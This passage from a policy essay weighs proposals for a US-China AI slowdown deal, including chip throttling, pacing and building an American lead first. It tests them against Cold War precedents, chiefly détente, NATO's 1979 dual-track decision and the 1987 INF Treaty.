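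The idea that détente bought time is harder to establish. Maurer's findings on why the Pentagon accepted the ABM Treaty give it some support, but the Soviet Union also used the time, roughly tripling its strategic warheads between 1972 and 1980. Ferguson also credits détente with giving Soviet leaders the confidence to overreach in Africa and Afghanistan. That overreach is hard to count as a success for a policy meant to ease tensions, and no American official seems to have planned it.

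Ferguson's account of détente leaves out China, which is odd in an essay about China policy. Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, three months before he went to Moscow, and Soviet leaders were deeply afraid of an American understanding with China. Kissinger's foreword mentions the "insistent Soviet concern about Chinese intentions" that Dobrynin brought to their meetings. That fear gave Brezhnev a strong reason to want good relations with Nixon, even if it meant overlooking the American mines in North Vietnam's harbours. Today Washington has no comparable third power to worry Beijing with, since Russia is close to China. Leaving this out favours the case for cooperation by making détente look easier to repeat than it is.

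Ferguson's 2026 argument compares China's position to the Soviet Union's between 1945 and 1949, but in those years Stalin, though behind and exposed, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and built a bomb as fast as he could. Xi did agree to talks in 2026 while China was behind, which gives the argument some support, but the talks have not yet produced any limits. Time is also short. Anthropic's estimate, which Ferguson cites, is that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and SALT I alone took two and a half years to negotiate.

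If détente helps the country under more strain to recover, a hawk could reply that China, which trails in AI, would gain most from it now. Ferguson answers that the United States is also under strain. It has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, it could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force without unacceptable losses, and its war with Iran used up munitions that will take many months to replace. These are reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan, but less clearly reasons to limit AI, where the United States leads. A president who accepted Ferguson's whole account of American weakness might decide against bargaining with the AI lead.

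## A threat tied to an offer: Goldstein and Salib and NATO's dual-track decision of 1979

Détente relied mostly on rewards, and its American critics complained that Moscow took them and gave little back. A newer proposal for AI, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), begins with a threat. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib start from the view that Beijing will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps China in second place for good. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", which means restricting the inputs that Chinese companies need to build advanced AI, to push China towards a deal that binds both countries. Of these inputs, Washington has the most power over chips and the machines that make them. Under the deal, which the subtitle describes as "Trade Throttling for Pacing", Washington would lift the restrictions and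 both countries would slow down.

The article appeared on 6 October 2026 in Lawfare, a website about national security law, soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had already argued for cooperation in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published in March 2025 after DeepSeek released r1, which performed as well as OpenAI's o1. They called collaboration America's rational response. By the autumn of 2026 they thought it would require some pressure.

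Goldstein and Salib's condition about second place is harder to meet than it sounds. If China's best models are a year behind and both countries slow to the same speed, China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If they agree on a common ceiling instead, American companies reach it and wait, and Chinese companies catch up a year later. A short agreement that both sides expected to lapse might also satisfy Beijing, but a lasting one would need something like the ceiling. An American president would then be threatening China to get a deal that lets China catch up. That deal could still be worthwhile if the models beyond the ceiling were dangerous enough, but it would be very hard to persuade Congress to support it.

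### Pacing without the threat

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was written before the September talks by the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank. It seeks pacing through "mutual self-interest" and makes no threat. Its fairly hard-headed argument is that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could endanger its rule. Party leaders probably think they have their own laboratories under control, so the model they fear most would come from an American company rushing to beat its competitors. They would want to know what Washington is doing about that company.

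The think tank asked for an "AI red phone", a regular working group on pacing, and a statement by Trump and Xi. It also wanted the two governments to define a "genuine security threat", a phrase it took from a Chinese state television post that distinguished such threats from technological competition. It wanted both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control, and thought the United States might publish some of it even if China did not, since Chinese companies could then build safer models, many of which anyone can download.

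It also wanted negotiators to keep disputes over American export controls and distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs) from taking over the talks. Goldstein and Salib would make control over China's inputs the centre of the bargain. Thorbecke's objection to bargaining with existential risks applies more to their proposal than to the think tank's.

The September summit produced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which roughly match the working group and the red phone, but no commitment on pacing. Two days earlier, Campbell (2026) had judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible. One summit is limited evidence, but shared interest has so far produced the parts that required little of either government.

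Whether a threat is necessary depends on what each government wants most. If each most wants both to hold back, it needs only good evidence that the other is doing so, which talks and inspection can supply. If each most wants to race while the other holds back, that evidence makes things worse, because each side then sees a chance to get ahead. Something has to make racing less attractive. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, which would make a threat unnecessary. Throttling is a remedy for governments that would rather race, but it makes racing less attractive only for China, so the American government would need a reason of its own to slow down.

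### A phrase without its history

The obvious Cold War parallel to Goldstein and Salib's plan is NATO's dual-track decision of 1979, which combined new missiles with an offer of talks. AI writers do use the phrase "dual-track", but it need not refer to that decision. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner called for "a dual-track strategy" without mentioning 1979. They meant that Washington should compete hard with China while the two countries cooperated against catastrophic risks. Their Cold War examples are the hotlines, the arms treaties, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests.

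In Goldstein and Salib's version, the two tracks run side by side, with no threat to do more on one if the other fails. This is closer to NATO's Harmel Report of 1967, which paired defence with détente as general policy. In the 1979 decision, each track depended on the other. A reader who knew this might expect a dual-track AI policy to include an ultimatum and a deadline, and might ask what happens if the deadline passes without a deal. Leaving these out makes the policy look gentler than NATO's, and so favours cooperation.

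Throttling is a threat tied to an offer, so it resembles the 1979 decision much more closely. Comparing the two is a useful outside test of the plan, whether or not its supporters think of it as a missile problem.

### The missiles that SALT left out

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any capital in Western Europe from deep inside Soviet territory. Its range of about 5,000 km was just under the 5,500 km at which a land-based missile counted as strategic, so the SALT ceilings did not apply to it. Since 1963 the United States had kept no land-based missiles in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union.

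In a London lecture in October 1977, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that once SALT had made the superpowers' long-range forces equal, Soviet advantages inside Europe would matter more. His warning reflected an old fear that an American president would not defend Bonn if doing so put American cities at risk. The pressure for new weapons therefore came partly from an ally. It grew after April 1978, when President Carter postponed the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill more by radiation than by blast. Schmidt had lost a good deal of political support by backing it, and European leaders wanted a decision that Washington would not abandon partway through.

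Carter, Schmidt and the leaders of Britain and France discussed the problem in Guadeloupe in January 1979 and favoured pairing new missiles with arms control talks. In East Berlin that October, Brezhnev tried to prevent the deployment by offering to cut medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed no new missiles.

### What the ministers agreed in Brussels

The foreign and defence ministers who met in Brussels on 12 December described their plan as "two parallel and complementary approaches". On the military side, the United States would deploy 572 single-warhead missiles. There would be 108 Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles that could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly low and take hours to arrive. All the Pershings would go to West Germany, which had insisted that at least one other country on the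 continent take missiles too.

| Host | Missiles planned | Position at the end of 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 Pershing II, 96 cruise | First Pershings had arrived |
| Britain | 160 cruise | First missiles had arrived |
| Italy | 112 cruise | Parliament had approved, first missiles had arrived |
| Belgium | 48 cruise | No final decision until 1985 |
| Netherlands | 48 cruise | No final decision until 1985 |

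The ministers also announced a cut that accounts of the decision often skip. The United States would withdraw 1,000 of its roughly 7,000 nuclear warheads in Europe as soon as feasible, and the 572 new ones would have to fit within the reduced total, so about 1,570 older warheads would go. In October 1983, just before the new missiles arrived, NATO ministers decided to remove another 1,400. The alliance was adding a weapon that frightened Moscow while shrinking its stockpile, and the reductions did not depend on the talks.

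The offer to Moscow was less definite than the deployment. The United States would negotiate over both sides' land-based missiles of this class, seeking equal ceilings, equal rights and adequate verification. The ministers promised to examine NATO's needs "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations". They did not say what result, if any, would be enough to cancel the deployment.

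The date came from the engineers. Neither missile would be ready before the end of 1983, which gave the negotiators four years.

### From the zero option to the walkout

Two weeks after the Brussels meeting, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Moscow at first refused to negotiate unless NATO withdrew its decision. It dropped that condition when Schmidt visited in the summer of 1980, and the two sides held preliminary talks in Geneva that autumn, just before Carter lost the presidency to Reagan.

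On 18 November 1981, Reagan proposed the zero option. The United States would cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Formal talks opened in Geneva twelve days later. The Soviet Union would have had to destroy several hundred missiles in return for the cancellation of missiles that did not exist yet, and Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, thought the proposal was a poor negotiating position. Critics suspected that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had pushed for it, liked it because the Soviet Union would reject it. But the zero option was a shrewd answer to the protesters, who also wanted no missiles in Europe.

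Soviet negotiators replied that a balance already existed if one counted British and French weapons and American aircraft. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, offered to keep only 162 SS-20s in Europe, to match Britain's 64 missiles and France's 98. NATO refused because the United States would have deployed none.

The negotiators came closest to a deal. On 16 July 1982 Paul Nitze, the chief American delegate, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva and worked out a package without instructions from either capital. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, with up to 225 warheads on the Soviet SS-20s and 300 on American cruise missiles. The United States would give up the Pershing II entirely, and Moscow would freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90. The United States would have more warheads, but its cruise missiles would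 take hours to reach their targets, while the Soviet missiles would take minutes. Officials in the Pentagon objected to losing the Pershings, and Reagan sided with them. Moscow then rejected the package too. The "walk in the woods" is still famous, partly because nobody knows whether either government would have accepted the package if the other had.

Meanwhile the missiles were dividing the countries that were supposed to host them. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and several hundred thousand in Amsterdam the next month. Women set up a peace camp outside the base at Greenham Common in England and stayed for years. Schmidt lost office in October 1982, more because of the economy than the missiles, and his party then turned against the policy he had started. In late October 1983, more than a million people protested across West Germany in a single weekend. At a Social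 Democratic conference that November, only 14 of about 400 delegates supported the policy.

Helmut Kohl, the Christian Democrat who replaced Schmidt, had won an election that March and kept to the deployment plan. The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common on 14 November. On 22 November the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, approved deployment by 286 votes to 226. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks the next day and refused to set a date for resuming them. In December it also let the separate talks on long-range weapons lapse. Andropov announced that he would station more nuclear missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The walkout came in the same month as a war scare, when some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack.

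NATO had wanted to get the SS-20s removed by threatening to deploy American missiles, without having to deploy them. At the end of 1983 the missiles were arriving and no negotiations were under way. The Soviet Union had more than 350 SS-20 launchers, up from around 130 when NATO took its decision. At three warheads per launcher, that was an increase from about 390 warheads to more than 1,050. At the start of 1984, the dual-track decision looked like a successful deployment but a failed negotiation. Moscow signed a treaty four years later, but how much the missiles contributed is disputed, and the answer depends on what changed in Moscow after 1983.

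### Maurer's case for doing it again

The closest strategic writing that names the precedent is about missiles, not AI. Maurer's *The Dual-Track Approach* (2019) urged the Trump administration to copy NATO as it prepared to leave the INF Treaty because of Russian cheating. The paper argued that the United States should threaten Russia and China with new intermediate-range missiles and say openly that it would trade them away for a better treaty that included China.

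Maurer argues from geography. The United States defends its allies across oceans, with ships and aircraft, and cheap land-based missiles let its rivals attack the ports and airfields it needs. It therefore gains more than they do if neither side has such missiles. But it also has allies near its rivals' borders, so American missiles in Japan or Germany can hit a rival's homeland, while Russian and Chinese missiles of the same range mostly cannot reach the American mainland. Deploying the American missiles therefore frightens Moscow and Beijing more than it benefits Washington, which makes them ideal to bargain away.

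Maurer discussed three versions. The United States could rely on more sea- and air-launched missiles, which allies would accept easily but Washington would never want to bargain away. It could encourage allies to build their own, but each ally that did so would be another government to persuade. Or it could deploy American missiles on allied soil, which would give it the strongest bargaining position but cause the most political trouble. He acknowledged that the 1983 deployment was "a near-run thing" and that nobody could guarantee allied support a second time.

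Maurer's history is sound in outline, but it goes straight from the arrival of the missiles to the treaty. He writes that prospects looked very poor in 1983 and that the superpowers signed "just five years later" (it was a little over four). He leaves out the Soviet walkout, the growth in SS-20s during the talks, the walk in the woods and the change of leadership in Moscow. Including them would show that the threat did not produce a treaty by its own deadline, and would raise the question of what else had to happen. The omission favours racing, though less than usual, because Maurer was complaining that the administration planned a buildup without an offer. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. In 2024 it sent the Philippines a launcher for missiles of the type the treaty had banned, without a comparable offer, and no new treaty has followed.

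### Would throttling work the same way?

NATO's threat had some practical advantages. The missiles were easy to count and would arrive on a known date, and the governments that had to accept them had said publicly that they would, or at least might.

Counting was easier in the missile talks partly because both sides were bargaining over the same kind of weapon. Negotiators could trade 75 launchers for 75 launchers, and even the dispute over British and French forces was about which missiles to include. American satellites could find SS-20 bases, though the launchers could drive away from them. Throttling for pacing instead trades chips and machines, which customs officers can in principle count, for the speed at which companies improve their models, which satellites cannot see. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking the use of computing power. This is probably the best available proxy, but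 it would miss better training methods, just as SALT I's launcher count missed extra warheads. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that the executive who proposed pacing concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach.

A threat to cut off supplies depends on the power to enforce the cutoff, and even chips are harder to track than missiles. Rational Security's *The “Alfred Hitchcock’s The Bird Dogs” Edition*, a November 2026 Lawfare podcast, covered a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which American officials suspect of helping divert advanced AI chips to China. Bessent publicly blamed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for failing to blacklist the company after months of warnings.

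Washington could easily announce a fixed date, but it would be harder to convince Beijing that it would keep to it. NATO stuck to one plan for four years, through changes of government in Washington, Rome and Bonn. American chip policy has not stayed the same for four years. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, after first asking for 20 percent. By December it had approved the more capable H200. In November 2026, Washington tightened its rules again. Given that record, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China would lose less by waiting than by making concessions.

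Advance notice also helps the threatened side, because a buyer who expects a cut-off can stock up. Tech Policy Press notes that Dutch sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again in 2024, a period when Chinese chipmakers had good reason to expect tighter controls. Four years' notice, such as NATO gave Moscow, would probably make a throttling threat ineffective. Four months' notice might not, but it would leave little time to negotiate the first arms-control-style agreement on AI.

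Allies matter in both cases, and the Netherlands is one of them each time. The MATCH Act, a House bill, would ban the sale of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China, whereas the present rules mostly name particular firms. Its immediate targets are lithography systems from the Dutch company ASML and etching and deposition tools from Tokyo Electron in Japan, so serious restrictions on these machines need Dutch and Japanese help. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that the Biden administration had to negotiate its controls with close allies that were key players in the industry. The Dutch government postponed its decision on hosting cruise missiles in 1979, postponed it again later, and agreed in 1985. The missiles never arrived because the superpowers signed the treaty first.

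Throttling should be easier for allies to accept than missiles were, because hosting a missile could make a country a nuclear target, while giving up sales only costs money. A Dutch prime minister is unlikely to face half a million protesters over lithography controls. But Schmidt had asked for an answer to the SS-20, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have made no comparable demand for a cut-off. Washington could try to compel them with rules covering foreign machines that contain American technology. Coerced allies might comply for a while, but the threat has to last until Beijing gives in, and that requires willing allies.

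Soviet commanders had no defence against a missile that arrived in ten minutes, whereas Beijing has been preparing for years to do without American chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) notes that American regulators approved advanced chip sales to some Chinese companies, but the Chinese authorities would not let the country's AI companies buy them, so a threat to withhold those chips is not very frightening. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls even strengthen China's drive for AI, because dependence on foreign supplies motivates it. If Sun is right, China would respond to throttling as the Soviet Union responded to NATO's threat from 1979 to 1983, by continuing to build. Chipmaking machines are a better lever than finished chips because they are harder to replace, but Washington also needs its allies most to restrict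 them.

Washington would also find it hard to give up the threat permanently. Replacing a missile the superpowers had destroyed would take years, but an American president can lift a chip restriction one month and restore it the next. A Chinese leader who slowed his country's AI in return would be relying on the next president as well as this one. Chipmaking machines already delivered would be a firmer concession, because Washington could not easily take them back, although ASML's engineers could stop servicing them.

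In December 1979, NATO put its deployment and its offer in the same document, so Brezhnev knew he faced both. The Biden administration introduced its main chip controls in October 2022 to hold China back, and did not say it would trade them for a mutual slowdown. Goldstein and Salib are in effect asking Washington to add the offer afterwards. Chinese commentators already doubt that any such offer would be sincere. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who think that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China.

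The present American government would not make the offer in any case. Hsiao reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September because the United States had to stay ahead of China. Bessent had told an audience the same week, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress read this remark hopefully, since it suggests that a Chinese promise to pause might change his mind. NATO also gave up little by making its offer, because in 1979 the missiles it proposed to limit did not yet exist and its members would have been glad not to need them. The equivalent offer now would require American companies to hold back the most advanced models in the world, and Washington could not get them to do so by threatening China.

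## A lead first, then a deal: McGuire and the INF Treaty of 1987

Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, but four years later Moscow signed a treaty that went further than the one Reagan had proposed in 1981. Chris McGuire, the former official who doubts that early talks achieve much, thinks the Soviet Union signed because it had decided it could not win, and that the United States should bring China to the same view before negotiating any limits on AI. He set out this policy in May 2026, before the Beijing summit, and the history behind it in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on 24 September, the day Xi visited the White House.

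### From eight months to 24

In May, McGuire put the American lead at about eight months. In his view, Beijing believes it can close a gap of that size, so it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology and would neither accept serious limits nor keep to them. He gave Washington three options. It could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope for good behaviour. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Chinese leaders. Or it could run a "maximum pressure" campaign, tightening the controls until the lead grew to 18 or 24 months. He recommended the third option, along with a dialogue limited to safety.

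McGuire calls a lead of that length "an eternity in AI development". This fits his claim that AI models, which he describes as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make the best American models four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. An 18-month lead would make them about 23 times as capable, and a 24-month lead 64 times. Nobody can measure capability precisely enough to check these multiples, but they give an idea of how much difference he thinks the extra year would make.

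McGuire argues that the American lead would grow because Chinese companies depend on American computing power. He expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. Chinese companies make up some of the shortfall by buying American chips, smuggling them, renting time on them abroad, or making their own with American tools. If Washington stopped all of this, Beijing would face models it feared and could not match, and even modest limits on American AI would look attractive. Beijing would also keep to the deal, because the United States could use its better models to detect and punish cheating.

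Goldstein and Salib assume that China will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently second, while McGuire wants to make China accept second place. His plan is easier to defend in Washington, because no president would have to explain why China was being allowed to catch up. But he says less about why a country two years ahead would accept limits on itself. The American plan for atomic control that Stalin rejected would have let the United States keep its weapons until the system was fully working. McGuire's argument for American restraint is that a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both countries. That threat is a good reason for Washington to want limits on what Chinese companies release, but a weaker reason to limit American laboratories.

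The Trump administration has since taken part of his advice. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on renting advanced chips through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies, and for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion.

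How much such rules could widen the gap depends partly on China's own chipmaking. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. They estimate that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, would double the American advantage in 2027, from six times to 12. By 2030 it could reach 17 times if Chinese chipmaking does badly, or fall to five times if it does well. Chinese leaders who expected it to do well could reasonably decide to wait for the gap to narrow.

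### The parity rule, treaty by treaty

In his September article, McGuire writes that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms was reached either when the two countries were already at "overall strategic parity" or when one of them had concluded that it could not win and preferred to lock in a disadvantage. He adds that no two unequal states have ever agreed to regulate a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's overall advantage, or that held back the weaker state before it had given up the race. A few paragraphs later, he writes "nearly every" instead of "every" when he describes the agreements reached at parity.

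These are the agreements he lists, with his reading of each and the main difficulty:

| Agreement | McGuire's reading | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Same limits on both, after both had tested a great deal | The United States had several times as many strategic weapons |
| SALT I, 1972 | A Soviet lead in missiles balanced an American lead in warheads | The balance depends on how one weighs a missile against a warhead |
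| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Same limits on both; better American technology, more Soviet deployment | The United States gave up using its better technology |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Same limits on both | None on strength, though it took effect only in 1990 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Equal ceilings | None on strength, though it never took effect |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The Soviet Union accepted a disadvantage | The two countries' long-range arsenals were still roughly equal |
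| START, 1991 | Equal ceilings | The Soviet Union was five months from collapse |
| New START, 2010 | Equal ceilings | Russia's economy was about a tenth the size of America's |

The rule works well for the 1970s, when the superpowers had roughly comparable arsenals and both knew it. It is harder to apply to the other treaties because McGuire does not define overall parity. The 1963 treaty breaks the rule if parity means equal nuclear strength, and the 1991 and 2010 treaties break it if parity includes economic strength. He explains the 1963 case by the number of tests each side had carried out, but that does not measure the balance of forces. He could say more simply that the test ban did little to constrain either arsenal and so does not belong on the list.

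New START poses a different problem for McGuire's argument. When it took effect in February 2011, the United States had 882 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 521. The ceiling was 700, so only the United States had to cut, and Russia could build up. McGuire could reply that Russia had plenty of warheads, so the American lead in launchers was not an overall advantage. But any agreement that two governments willingly sign gives each of them something, so a historian can nearly always find offsetting advantages and call the result parity.

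A stricter version of the rule would name the measure in advance. That would be difficult for AI, as McGuire's own remarks show. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from the spring of 2026, he said that China might put AI to use faster than the United States, and that it has more people, data and energy. The United States has better models and far more chips. Someone willing to balance Soviet launchers against American warheads could balance these advantages too, and conclude that the two countries are now at overall parity. By McGuire's rule, 2026 would then be a good time for a treaty.

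The first Trump administration's failed attempt to bring China into a nuclear arms treaty with the United States and Russia is better evidence for the rule. According to a 2020 Carnegie Endowment article, the United States had about 3,800 active warheads and China perhaps fewer than 300. Beijing might have accepted equal limits, but Washington would not, and negotiations never got going. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. If Beijing becomes more willing to negotiate as its arsenal grows, that will support McGuire's argument.

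Other advocates of a lead disagree with McGuire about near-equality. *Emerging Technologies and Next Generation Arms Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that Russia and China have little reason to discuss limits on new military technology because they are "near-peers" and the United States has no clear advantage. Its advice to American officials is much like McGuire's, but by his own reading, six of his eight agreements came from parity between near-peers, or seven if one accepts an odd measure of parity for the test ban. Only the INF Treaty clearly supports the approach he recommends for China.

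### Two naval agreements

The best-known agreement between unequal powers, the Washington Naval Treaty, is older than nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922. It limited the total weight of their battleships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five countries also agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years.

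Japan wanted 70 percent of the American figure and settled for 60. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan could not afford a building race with the United States, so this part of the history fits McGuire's argument. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made the Japanese fleet safer in its own waters.

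The American side of the bargain fits McGuire's argument less well. In 1921 the United States had an enormous naval building programme under way, and its navy would probably have become the strongest in the world if Congress had kept funding the programme. But Congress was tired of paying for it, and partly for that reason Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, 15 of them still under construction. Britain, which had been the leading naval power for a century, accepted equality with the United States. McGuire can answer that Britain knew it could not outspend the Americans, and that his rule is about bilateral deals, while this treaty had five parties. But his broader claim is about any two unequal states, and Hughes gave up a lead that he had good reason to expect.

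In June 1935 Britain and Germany signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of Britain's tonnage. Germany was far behind and had certainly not given up competing. The agreement is technically an exception to McGuire's rule, but it hardly weakens the rule, because the limit was so far above the size of Germany's fleet that Germany could build freely for years, and Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

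Japan's acceptance of second place did not last either. Its naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. McGuire's plan carries a similar risk. If China signed because it thought it had lost, a new chip design or a better training method could change its mind, and AI advances much faster than shipbuilding.

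The naval negotiators could also measure fleets by tonnage. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* points out that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". A model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what it can do, and research that broke a treaty would look the same as research that obeyed it.

### From a new general secretary to a treaty

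Moscow returned to the talks before Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In January 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the US secretary of state, George Shultz, agreed to open new negotiations on long-range missiles, intermediate-range missiles and space weapons. Konstantin Chernenko, who had succeeded Andropov, no longer insisted that NATO remove its new missiles first. But he made no important concessions, and the number of SS-20 launchers kept rising, to more than 400.

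Gorbachev became general secretary on 11 March 1985. In April he froze SS-20 deployments in Europe, and in August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about 18 months, although the United States went on testing. He met Reagan in Geneva that November. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, starting with the removal of American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He had also dropped the old demand for a Soviet force to match Britain's and France's, though he still wanted those two countries to freeze theirs.

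Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to accept deep cuts in long-range weapons and the removal of all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, provided that Reagan kept to the ABM Treaty for ten years and confined tests of space-based defences to the laboratory. This condition was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile shield that Reagan had announced in 1983. Overnight, officials agreed on ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads per side, which later became the basis of START. The leaders also agreed to limit each side to 100 intermediate-range warheads, all outside Europe. By the second afternoon they were discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted on the word "laboratory", which Reagan would not accept, and they left without signing anything.

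On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would settle the intermediate-range missiles separately, without any limit on SDI. In April he offered Shultz the elimination of shorter-range missiles too, including the SS-23. This infuriated Soviet officers, who said the SS-23 could fly only 400 km, below the treaty's eventual minimum of 500 km. In July Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads he had wanted to keep in Asia. In August Chancellor Kohl promised to scrap West Germany's 72 older Pershing missiles, whose warheads belonged to the United States. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December.

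It gave both countries three years to destroy all the missiles it covered, conventional as well as nuclear, and banned them from making more. They destroyed:

| Missiles | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 1,000 to 5,500 km | 677 (234 Pershing II, 443 cruise) | 889 (including 654 SS-20) |
| Range of 500 to 1,000 km | 169 (Pershing IA) | 957 (718 SS-12, 239 SS-23) |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

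The gap in warheads was wider. Each SS-20 carried three and every other missile one, so the Soviet missiles could carry 1,846 + (2 × 654) = 3,154 warheads, against 846 for the American ones. McGuire adds that the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was ahead. He is right that the treaty favoured Washington on paper. More than half of the Soviet missiles destroyed were shorter-range types that Reagan had not asked for in his 1981 offer.

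The trade was better for Moscow than it looks from the totals, though. The treaty let each side remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles. Gorbachev gave up weapons that threatened Western Europe to get rid of weapons that threatened the Soviet Union, and he kept thousands of long-range warheads aimed at the United States. These terms don't quite fit the idea that Moscow thought it had lost the arms race.

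### Why Moscow signed

In McGuire's account, Gorbachev had concluded by 1987 that the Soviet Union could not afford to continue the arms race, particularly because American advances in missile defence and precision weapons were weakening its position. His account combines two of the four explanations historians usually give, and there is Soviet evidence for all four.

John Lewis Gaddis, in the 2005 edition of *Strategies of Containment*, credits Reagan with recognising how weak the Soviet system was and putting pressure on it. Gorbachev feared the Pershings, which he compared to a pistol held to his country's head. In his memoirs he called his predecessors' deployment of the SS-20 a reckless adventure. If NATO had not deployed its missiles, he would have had less reason to give up his own, and the United States would have had no comparable missiles to trade.

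The evidence is much weaker for SDI, the American missile defence programme, which McGuire mentions first. Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on SDI to get the treaty, which he would hardly have done if fear of it had driven him to sign. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), concludes that Soviet experts came to think they could defeat SDI with fairly cheap countermeasures. He also thinks the programme hindered arms control, and the Reykjavik summit tends to support this.

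The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), make the best case that economic strain drove Soviet retrenchment. Soviet growth had been slowing for years, the military took an enormous share of output, and the price of oil, a main Soviet export, roughly halved in 1986. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that many conservatives in the party and the army also accepted the need to retrench. The best single piece of evidence I know of for McGuire's view is Gorbachev's warning to colleagues before Reykjavik that without compromises the country would be drawn into a new round of the arms race, and would lose it because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

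But the treaty itself saved Moscow little money, because the SS-20s were already paid for and destroying them under inspection also cost money. By most estimates, Soviet military spending kept rising until the end of the decade, and Gorbachev announced his big cut in troops a year after he signed. Economic weakness gave him a reason to end the competition, but it did not determine when he would do so or what he would give up first.

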